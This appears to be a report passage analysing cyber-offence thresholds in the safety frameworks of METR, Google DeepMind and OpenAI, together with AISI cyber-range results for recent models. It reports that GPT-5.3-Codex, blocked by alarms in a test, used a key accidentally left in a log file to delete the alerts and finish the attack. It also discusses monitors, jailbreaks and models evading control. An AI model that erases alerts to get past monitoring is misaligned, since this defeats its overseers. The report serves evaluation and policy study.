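To find out which stages of an attack took the most work and money, the researchers picked thirteen major attacks since 2010. These included WannaCry, NotPetya, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a colleague of median skill would need for each stage to repeat the attack without AI. A second expert checked or independently estimated every case. The researchers called a stage a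 bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious program or message | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
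| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, does damage or pursues some other goal | 5 | 18% |

Because these shares differ, it matters which skill a test covers. At these average costs, a model that made exploitation free would let an attacker carry out about 11% more attacks on the same budget, while one that made weaponization free would allow about 56% more. A beginner who could not do that stage at all would gain much more, because the attack would become possible for the first time.

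The researchers then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges that matched the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting flaws. These rates are rough because there were so few challenges, but they support the paper's criticism that most tests focused on exploitation and neglected evasion and lasting access, where models might already be more useful. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough abilities.

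The cost estimates are also fragile. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies reached many organizations through a software supplier. A skilled Google employee is an odd stand-in for a criminal gang. The researchers hoped to give each model a "cost differential score", but they published a heatmap of possible savings instead. Their method helps a developer choose what to test, but it sets no cutoff for savings, so the developer still has to decide how much uplift is too much.

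### A threshold that someone could test

METR made that decision for an imaginary company in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which contains two cyber tiers with safeguards for each. METR wrote it mainly to show how a developer might meet the European Union's code of practice for AI. It warned that the safeguards might not be enough and that the document was not what it would recommend if there were no regulation.

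The first tier covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than human experts would charge. In practice, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The company must then protect the model's weights against most thieves, check the identity of anyone who wants advanced hacking help, monitor for criminal use, and do its best to block harmful answers. The second tier raises the threshold from eight hours to 40 and adds security against sophisticated state attackers, advance notice to government cyber agencies, and strict vetting of users.

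Both tiers are binding on paper. An outsider could check a claim that a model was below them, but would need four kinds of data.

The first is how long people need. Suppose five experts try a challenge. Four finish in 5, 6, 8 and 11 hours, and the fifth gives up after 12. If the testers count the fifth as the slowest, the median is eight hours and the challenge qualifies. If they leave the fifth out, the median falls to seven hours and the challenge does not qualify. The rule therefore has to define who counts as an expert and how to count failed attempts.

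Testers also need enough challenges to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves 11 out of 20, its score is 55%, but its true success rate could plausibly be from 34% to 74%. At 110 out of 200, the range is 48% to 62%. Showing that a model with this score was really above 50% would take about 400 challenges. If five experts each spent an average of eight hours on every challenge, they would work 16,000 hours in total. At the salary of $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, this would cost about $4 million.

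Third, testers have to give the model good tools and enough computing power to do its best. METR's comparison with human costs suggests a limit on spending. Eight hours of an expert's time costs about $2,000 at the same salary, so a model that succeeds for less meets the cost condition.

Finally, the challenges have to resemble damaging attacks, and the testers should keep them secret so that no model can train on the answers. This is the hardest requirement to verify. The test would also miss a model that cannot finish an attack alone but greatly helps a human, as would OpenAI's 2023 scale. METR acknowledged that companies might need further tiers for this kind of uplift and referred them to Google DeepMind's paper.

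Testing costs much less if the developer has to prove that its model is safe, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. With only 20 challenges, the developer could be reasonably confident that a model that solved five or fewer had a true success rate below 50%. A model that solved six or more would get the safeguards, even though it might not need them. The experts' time would cost about $200,000, which a leading developer can easily afford.

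AISI already collects similar data by estimating the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which would take two years at the first rate and 14 months at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI could not yet tell whether the jump would continue.

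A developer that relied on such forecasts could easily have been late. But the errors were in predicting when a model would cross a threshold, and the developer could still test each new model against that threshold.

### AISI's ranges, from April to December 2026

Cyber ranges address the complaint about puzzles more directly, because the model has to complete the whole attack. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

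The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score. The time estimates had used a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, which may have made models look weaker than they were.

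*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI then worked with the security company SpecterOps on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's NCSC helped review the design.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
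|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
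| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, calls the results a rapid advance since April. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

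The conditions still favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. Unlike most companies' networks, the range had no cloud services and no real users.

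AISI had also misconfigured the network, which let the models skip part of the intended attack by reaching protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens the claim that they could have beaten the range as designed. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the evidence that the newer models are much better is stronger than the evidence about what they could do to a well-defended company.

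That may be enough for a threshold. A developer does not need to know exactly how far a model is above the threshold, and can still use a range that every new model beats to identify which models have crossed it. AISI will need harder ranges to measure further progress, but a company could have required safeguards for models that succeeded on The Last Ones while AISI was building the next range.

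AISI estimated that The Last Ones represents about 20 hours of expert work, well over the eight hours in METR's first tier. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 11% to 60%, and one range is not a representative set of challenges. Even so, a developer required to show that its model fell below that tier could hardly have done so for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

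### Biological risk was hard to measure too

Anthropic applied its biological threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed it. METR's example framework takes a similar approach. It sets no score for its chemical and biological weapons tier, but places a model there by default if it performs about as well on indirect tests as Opus 4 or either of two other models whose developers took similar precautions. A laboratory study could later overturn that placement.

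Cyber offense is easier to test than biological weapons capability in some important ways. A model can attack real software on an isolated computer, and the tester can see at once whether it got in. The model can also attempt a whole operation on a simulated network as often as the tester likes. Nobody can run the equivalent experiments with biological weapons. The difficulty of measurement alone therefore can't explain why Anthropic set a binding threshold for biological weapons but not for cyber offense.

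The best reply is that a false alarm does more harm in cybersecurity than in biology. A filter for biological weapons can target a narrow subject that few users ask about, but a filter for hacking may interrupt security work and ordinary programming. Hacking skills are also hard to separate from programming skills. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that added safeguards whenever it was unsure might soon have them on every good coding model. And a model that could help one amateur start a pandemic is plainly too dangerous, while the harm from a model that can break into a small network depends on how many people use it and how well their targets defend themselves.

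This reply justifies milder safeguards better than it justifies having no threshold. A developer could set milder safeguards for cyber, as METR's example does. For biological weapons, the example requires filters that withstand thousands of hours of attempts to defeat them. For the first cyber tier, it requires only a best effort at filtering and relies more on identity checks and monitoring. Protecting the weights from theft barely affects legitimate users, so doing it because of a false alarm would cause little harm.

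OpenAI later applied the precautionary approach to cyber offense. In 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its Critical cyber level, and began preparing on that basis while testing was still under way.

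## Google DeepMind's cyber levels and the alerts set off by Gemini models

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds further protections. The framework has included an early warning since its first version. Google sets an earlier alert threshold, which is meant to give it time to prepare before a model reaches the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in 2025, and several later models have crossed it too. Google found that none of these models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the CCL.

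### How the wording changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) has two cyber levels. A model reaches the autonomy level if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on "organizations with a limited security posture", such as an online shop with a flaw in its invoices. It reaches the enablement level if it is capable of "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", for example on a country's critical infrastructure. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described such risks as beyond the reach of models at the time.

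In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) redefined both levels by cost. A model reached the autonomy level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on weakly protected organizations, whether or not it fully automated them. The enablement level, renamed "cyber uplift", now required significant help with high-impact attacks and cost savings of "an order of magnitude or more". Its definition no longer mentioned amateurs. Google DeepMind was now more worried about fairly well-resourced attackers, who could strike businesses, governments and infrastructure more often if each attack cost less.

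A model could help attackers a great deal without providing the tenfold saving that the level requires. Google DeepMind researchers later estimated how the cost of a major attack divides among its seven stages. On their average figures, a model that eliminated the cost of the four most expensive stages would still leave 17% of the total, a reduction of about sixfold. A tenfold reduction would require eliminating the cost of five stages.

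Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced both cyber levels with a single one in September 2025. A model reaches that level if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment.

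The new definition is more closely tied to harm, which depends on how many people use a model to attack and how well their targets defend themselves. Under version 3.0, a threefold saving could count if it led to enough damaging attacks, and even a tenfold saving might not count if defenders stopped the attacks. But the new definition is much harder for an outsider to check, because version 2.0 had a number, while version 3.0 gives no figure for either "sufficient" or "severe" and is close to circular without one.

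Google's old autonomy level covered cheap, automated attacks on poorly protected organizations, which is roughly what Britain's NCSC saw in the fall of 2026. Such attacks may still count under the merged level, but only if Google considers them "high impact" and the added harm severe.

In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, kept the cyber definition word for word but changed the associated protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed version 3.1 as the newest in late July 2026.

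### The weakening promise to pause

Google's promise to stop work also changed. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind "would" put further deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests, if a model crossed the early warning threshold before the right protections were ready. Under version 2.0, the response plan "may" involve such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention putting development on hold.

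The remaining condition applies to release, so Google can keep developing a model that has reached the cyber CCL without any safeguards against misuse by customers, as long as it judges the weights secure enough. On paper, OpenAI's 2023 rule was stricter, because a forecast that a model would reach Critical was enough to halt training.

### What Google recommends and what it requires

Google recommends a level of security to protect models against theft. It requires a review before release to address misuse by customers, but does not specify which safeguards to use.

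| Version | Security for the weights at the cyber level | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Five possible levels, none assigned to cyber | Four possible levels, none assigned to cyber |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Security level 2, recommended | Safety case and internal approval required before general release |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Security level 2, recommended | Safety case and internal approval required before external release |
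| 3.1, April 2026 | Security level 2+, recommended | As in 3.0, with a more detailed assessment of the remaining risk |

Since version 2.0, the framework's security levels have followed a scale from RAND, a US research organization. Google created level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures may include background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour.

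Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but it recommends no more than security level 2+ for one. It expects automated defenses and other adaptation by society to limit the damage, and it argues that tighter security would slow innovation. Google uses the argument about defenders here to justify a moderate level of security rather than the lack of a threshold. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

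Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes security as a collective problem, since one company's precautions achieve much less if its rivals leave equally capable models unprotected. That is true, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others. Google can accept less than the higher security standard if it judges a lower level adequate, for instance because that level matches the security of similar models elsewhere. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, therefore overstates the policy when it says the company has committed to the higher standard.

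The rule on misuse is firmer. Once a model reaches the CCL, Google has to write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risk of severe harm is now acceptable. Google can't release the model to outside users until the responsible internal body approves it. Google lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and rewards for reporting weaknesses, but requires none of them.

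This moved Google's cyber level from around step 3 or 4 in 2024 to a procedural form of step 5 in 2025, on the five-step scale of how firmly a framework treats a risk. Google has to hold the model back until it is satisfied, but it sets the standard itself. It may also conclude that its release would add little risk if another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

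### What happens after an alert

Under version 3.1, the process works as follows.

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs early warning evaluations, which are tests based on the kinds of attack it considers most dangerous. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they have become capable enough to undermine its earlier conclusion.
2. Google compares the results with the alert threshold. Expert opinion and other evidence can also count.
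3. If the model is over the threshold, Google's experts, with outside help if necessary, judge how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses.
4. Google draws up a response plan. Most plans involve adding safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.

An alert neither requires a safety case nor blocks release. Google considers a model acceptable if it has reached no CCL or other formal capability level, even if it has set off an alert.

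The framework allows one exception to the testing rule. Google may give a model to a small number of trusted testers before a full assessment if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even with a model that had reached the CCL. This makes sense for outside safety testers, who generally need early access to do their work.

The right alert threshold depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the CCL, scores rise by 5 points a month, and Google tests every four months. A model could gain 20 points between tests, so the alert has to go off at 60 or below. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, Google has to either lower the threshold to 40 or keep it at 60 and test every two months.

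In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model's training, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. Later versions have no fixed interval. Google says only that it may test more often or adjust the threshold if fast progress makes the buffer too small. In the example, the adjustment would lower the threshold. The option in step 4 presumably does the opposite, raising a threshold that set off an alert too early.

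Both adjustments are reasonable, because a company that could never correct a badly set threshold would soon start ignoring its alerts. The danger is that commercial pressure could also lead Google to raise the threshold when an alert is inconvenient. Version 2.0 named the internal councils that might review and approve a response plan. Version 3.1 refers only to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to the "appropriate" governance function, so outsiders will find it harder to tell who would make the decision.

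### The alerts from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the company applied its cyber critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift, but Google then confirmed that neither had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold again in November 2025, after Google had adopted the new definition.

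The tests followed a method for breaking attacks into stages, which Google DeepMind's researchers had published that spring. Google and an outside partner built 50 challenges around four skills: gathering information about a target, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Twelve of the challenges were hard, meaning they would suit an experienced professional. Each covered a single task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw.

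Google gave the model a program that prompted it to plan and revise its plans, and let it run commands and search the web. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and got full credit if it succeeded once. This generous scoring suits a test meant to give early warning.

The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of those 11, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records, decided the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved.

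Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for the models and had already started on a harder set. The 13 new challenges simulate whole attacks and together cover all seven types of attack in the researchers' method. One challenge might require a model to study the target, exploit a flaw, map the network it has entered and then break into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish, which was Google's main reason for finding that the model was still below the CCL.

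Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as using well-defined tools and basic analysis of compiled programs, but did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google considered this consistent with its own results. It released the model with its existing safeguards against cyber misuse, which it judged to reduce the risk substantially.

The finding was reasonable, but a score of zero makes it look more certain than it was. Google called the results preliminary. With 13 challenges, zero successes are consistent with a model that could solve up to about a fifth of all challenges of this kind. The score also ignores partial progress, so a model that failed at the last step of every attack would get the same result as one that failed at the first. Partial progress matters because the CCL is about uplift to human attackers, who can finish the remaining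 steps themselves.

Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber abilities than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms. Google again found that the model had not reached the CCL, and it kept its safeguards active.

The September 2025 change of definition had a different effect on the alert for biological and chemical weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off that alert too, and Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL until it did further analysis. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although Google kept its safeguards as a precaution. Google said the update was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The revision may well have been an improvement, but it also meant that a newer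 model could avoid setting off an alert that an older one had set off. Gemini models still set off the cyber alert after the same revision, which makes that alert somewhat more convincing.

### Gemini 4

Google released its next generation differently, launching Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a still stronger model and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. Defenders also got that model first, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

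Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the cyber CCL. It also includes independent external tests and separate checks of whether the cyber safeguards cover the right requests and withstand jailbreaks.

Google can limit access to a model at any level of ability, so the restricted releases do not show whether either model reached the CCL. They do suggest that the CCL had little to do with some of the most important decisions. None of the four versions of the framework requires Google to give defenders a head start, even when a model has set off an alert or reached the CCL. Google could count limited access as a safeguard in a safety case, since small private releases pose less risk than public ones, but it could instead have released the model to everyone with good filters.

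### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which a model reaches when it may cause significant but not severe harm. Flynn and colleagues say the purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Google set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might be able to evade human control. It did not set one for cyber offense or harmful manipulation, though it said it might add more TCLs as it understands the threats better. Its October report on Argon has a section on the weapons TCL but none on a cyber TCL.

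| Threshold | What it means | What Google has to do | Applies to cyber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment | Study the risk and adopt a response plan | Yes |
| TCL | A model may cause significant but not severe harm | For misuse, develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and approve it before external release | No |
| CCL | A model may cause severe harm | Do the same, and support the assessment with a safety case | Yes |

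An alert matters only because it signals that a model may later reach the CCL, while a TCL applies to harm that is serious in itself. A TCL also binds Google more tightly, because Google would have to revise the published framework to change it, but can move an alert threshold in a response plan.

Cyber offense seems the most natural place for a TCL. A ransomware attack on a hospital or the theft of a million people's records does significant harm, though far less than a major blackout, and such attacks are common. Google gave no specific reason for leaving cyber out. It may have thought a TCL unnecessary because it already applied safeguards after each alert, and the practical result may be similar. But Google chose to keep those safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, whereas a TCL would have required it to assess them and approve the remaining risk before release.

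### What would count as crossing

The alerts helped by drawing attention to the cyber abilities of Gemini models well before anyone thought those models could carry out a major attack alone. Google also had harder tests ready when the old ones were nearly exhausted. Anthropic's policy did not require it to make a plan when its own tests ran out.

Still, one model after another has set off the alert without reaching the CCL. This may be because progress was slower than Google feared, or because Google set the alert to go off too early. Google also rewrote the CCL after the first alerts, which may have made it harder to reach. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Google didn't say how many challenges Gemini 3 Pro would have had to solve to reach the CCL.

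Google responds that the CCL was never meant to be a score. Its cybersecurity experts look at all the results and judge how much a model would reduce the cost of serious attacks and how much harm would follow. Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". To allow for error, when it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and adds protections, as it initially did for Deep Think and biological weapons.

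I think this is a fair defense of using judgment, because a fixed score can become meaningless within a year. But Google could still have constrained that judgment by announcing before testing that a model which completed, say, 3 of the 13 simulated attacks would count as "cannot rule out" unless Google's experts published reasons why it should not. Google would have kept the final decision, and readers would have known what the experts had to explain.

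*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that thresholds are often hard to audit. That objection applies more strongly to Google's cyber CCL since 2025, when Google replaced the criterion of a tenfold saving with an undefined amount of harm. Google's allowance for competitors' releases is also open to the criticism in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The buffer may also be smaller than the alerts suggested. Five months after Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete any of Google's simulated attacks, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network. This shows that a single new model can complete some whole attacks where earlier models failed, though the tests differ, so it does not show that a Gemini model was about to do the same. An alert that has already been active for a year gives a company no extra warning of such a jump.

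## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and its first High cyber ratings

In February 2026, OpenAI became the first of the three companies to treat a model as having crossed a cyber threshold that required safeguards. It was applying version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which had replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. Version 2 kept binding thresholds for cyber offense but cut the number of levels from four to two and changed how OpenAI decides whether a dangerous model is safe to release.

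### The cyber levels before and after

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and Medium | Two levels for models that gave attackers little help or made them faster | Removed |
| High, by exploiting flaws | Finds high-value exploits against well-defended targets and shows that they work | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| High, by whole attacks | Carries out an operation alone from a detailed plan | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
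| Critical, by exploiting flaws | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software | Builds them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical, by whole attacks | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Unchanged |
| Condition for release | A rating of Medium or below after safeguards | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
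| Condition for further development | A rating of High or below after safeguards | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings because it could release a model at either level, so the difference between them did not affect its decisions. But the ratings had shown outsiders how models were improving, for instance when deep research was rated Medium. Version 2 has no rating for smaller improvements, such as a model that only halves the time an expert needs.

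A model now reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is anything that limits the number of attacks, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. OpenAI gives the two kinds of automation in the table as examples, so the definition could also cover a model that removes a bottleneck while a human still directs it. Mowshowitz had criticized the beta for missing such models. OpenAI's December 2025 description of High clearly includes them, because a model could qualify if it could "meaningfully assist with" complex, stealthy intrusions. Two months later, however, OpenAI assessed its first High model only against the two kinds of automation.

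Changing "all software" to "many" systems fixed the flaw that Mowshowitz had pointed out in the old Critical level. But the systems now also have to be critical and well defended, and the exploits still have to cover every level of severity. OpenAI's explanation of the danger still refers to exploits "for all software", which looks like a leftover from the beta.

### What OpenAI has to do at each level

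For a model rated High, OpenAI must protect against theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outside users. If the rating is for cyber offense, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Only a High cyber rating brings this last requirement, so on paper OpenAI's rules for High models are stricter for hacking than for biological weapons. Its reason is that a model good at hacking might get past the isolation and monitoring used to control it, which would weaken protection against every other risk too.

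The security requirement is less exact. OpenAI lists practices such as multi-factor login, restricted access and outside audits, but does not say how capable a thief they must stop.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards but no longer requires a halt.

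The biggest change was in how OpenAI judges safeguards. The beta's approach was to repeat the capability tests with safeguards in place, which Version 2 calls "flawed". A model that refuses every question on a hacking test would get a low score even if one jailbreak unlocked all its abilities.

OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, which shows what an attacker could get out of it. It then judges the safeguards separately, and it can argue for them in any of three ways:

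- users can't get harmful help out of the model, even with jailbreaks;
- monitoring will catch attackers before they do too much harm;
- the people with access are trustworthy.

This method is better, but its standard is less definite. The beta required a particular rating, while version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. None of the safeguards it lists as examples is mandatory. The chief executive or a delegate still makes the final decision.

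### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only if lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

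If another company released an open-weight model that could automate attacks on well-defended networks, and users quickly stripped out its protections, filters on an equally capable OpenAI model would do little good because attackers could use the other model. OpenAI could relax its filters if it publicly acknowledged doing so, remained more protective than the competitor, and stayed within the limit on overall risk. Remaining more protective would be easy, since almost any safeguard is stronger than none. The limit on overall risk matters more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Outsiders could most easily check the public acknowledgment.

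When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers under the framework is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A competitor's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary approval without OpenAI invoking the clause or taking on the duty that comes with it.

### From GPT-5 to the first High rating

OpenAI rated a model High for biology before it rated one High for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned in June 2025 that coming models might reach High for biological weapons, and ChatGPT Agent reached that level in July. The same framework set thresholds with required safeguards for both fields, so the lack of a cyber threshold can't explain why the first High cyber rating came seven months later.

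Scores on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges then rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialized for programming. OpenAI judged the later model "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and expected models to cross that threshold soon.

In December, OpenAI began planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High cyber threshold. This did not commit it to treating every new model as High, and it rated GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold while repeating that future models could reach it. Under its framework, OpenAI was already supposed to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to reach High, and the new planning rule gave staff time to build them.

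OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, confirms that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first launch treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, less cautiously called it "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity".

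OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently. It used one test for each skill and set a threshold on each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests were easier than attacks on well-defended networks.

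On professional capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks copies of real web applications with known flaws but gets no description of the flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 87% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

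The cyber range showed progress much more clearly. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one attack, the model had to notice that a server was running altered software, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and then break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed.

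In another scenario, the model set off too many alarms and the range stopped it from finishing. It then searched the machine and found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log file. It used the key to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the attack. The model failed the scenario once OpenAI removed the key, and OpenAI did not count the scenario among the twelve.

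Outside testing was less conclusive. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges and 72% of those on finding and exploiting flaws, while the general-purpose GPT-5.2 had scored 100% and 80%. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about whether the model was High as a reason to apply the new safeguards, just as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. If OpenAI had required proof, it could reasonably have released the model without them.

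### The safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk security questions, refuse harmful actions such as stealing passwords, and give only limited help with advanced dual-use techniques. It also added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags material about cybersecurity and a second model checks whether that material is harmful or high-risk dual-use.

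OpenAI tested the second-stage monitor on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 89% of the risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to miss fewer attacks. It acknowledged that the extra reviews could delay the discovery of real attackers.

The monitor can send a risky request to a less capable model. It also adds to a record of each account's behavior. Repeated flags can lead to expert review, a warning, reduced access or a ban.

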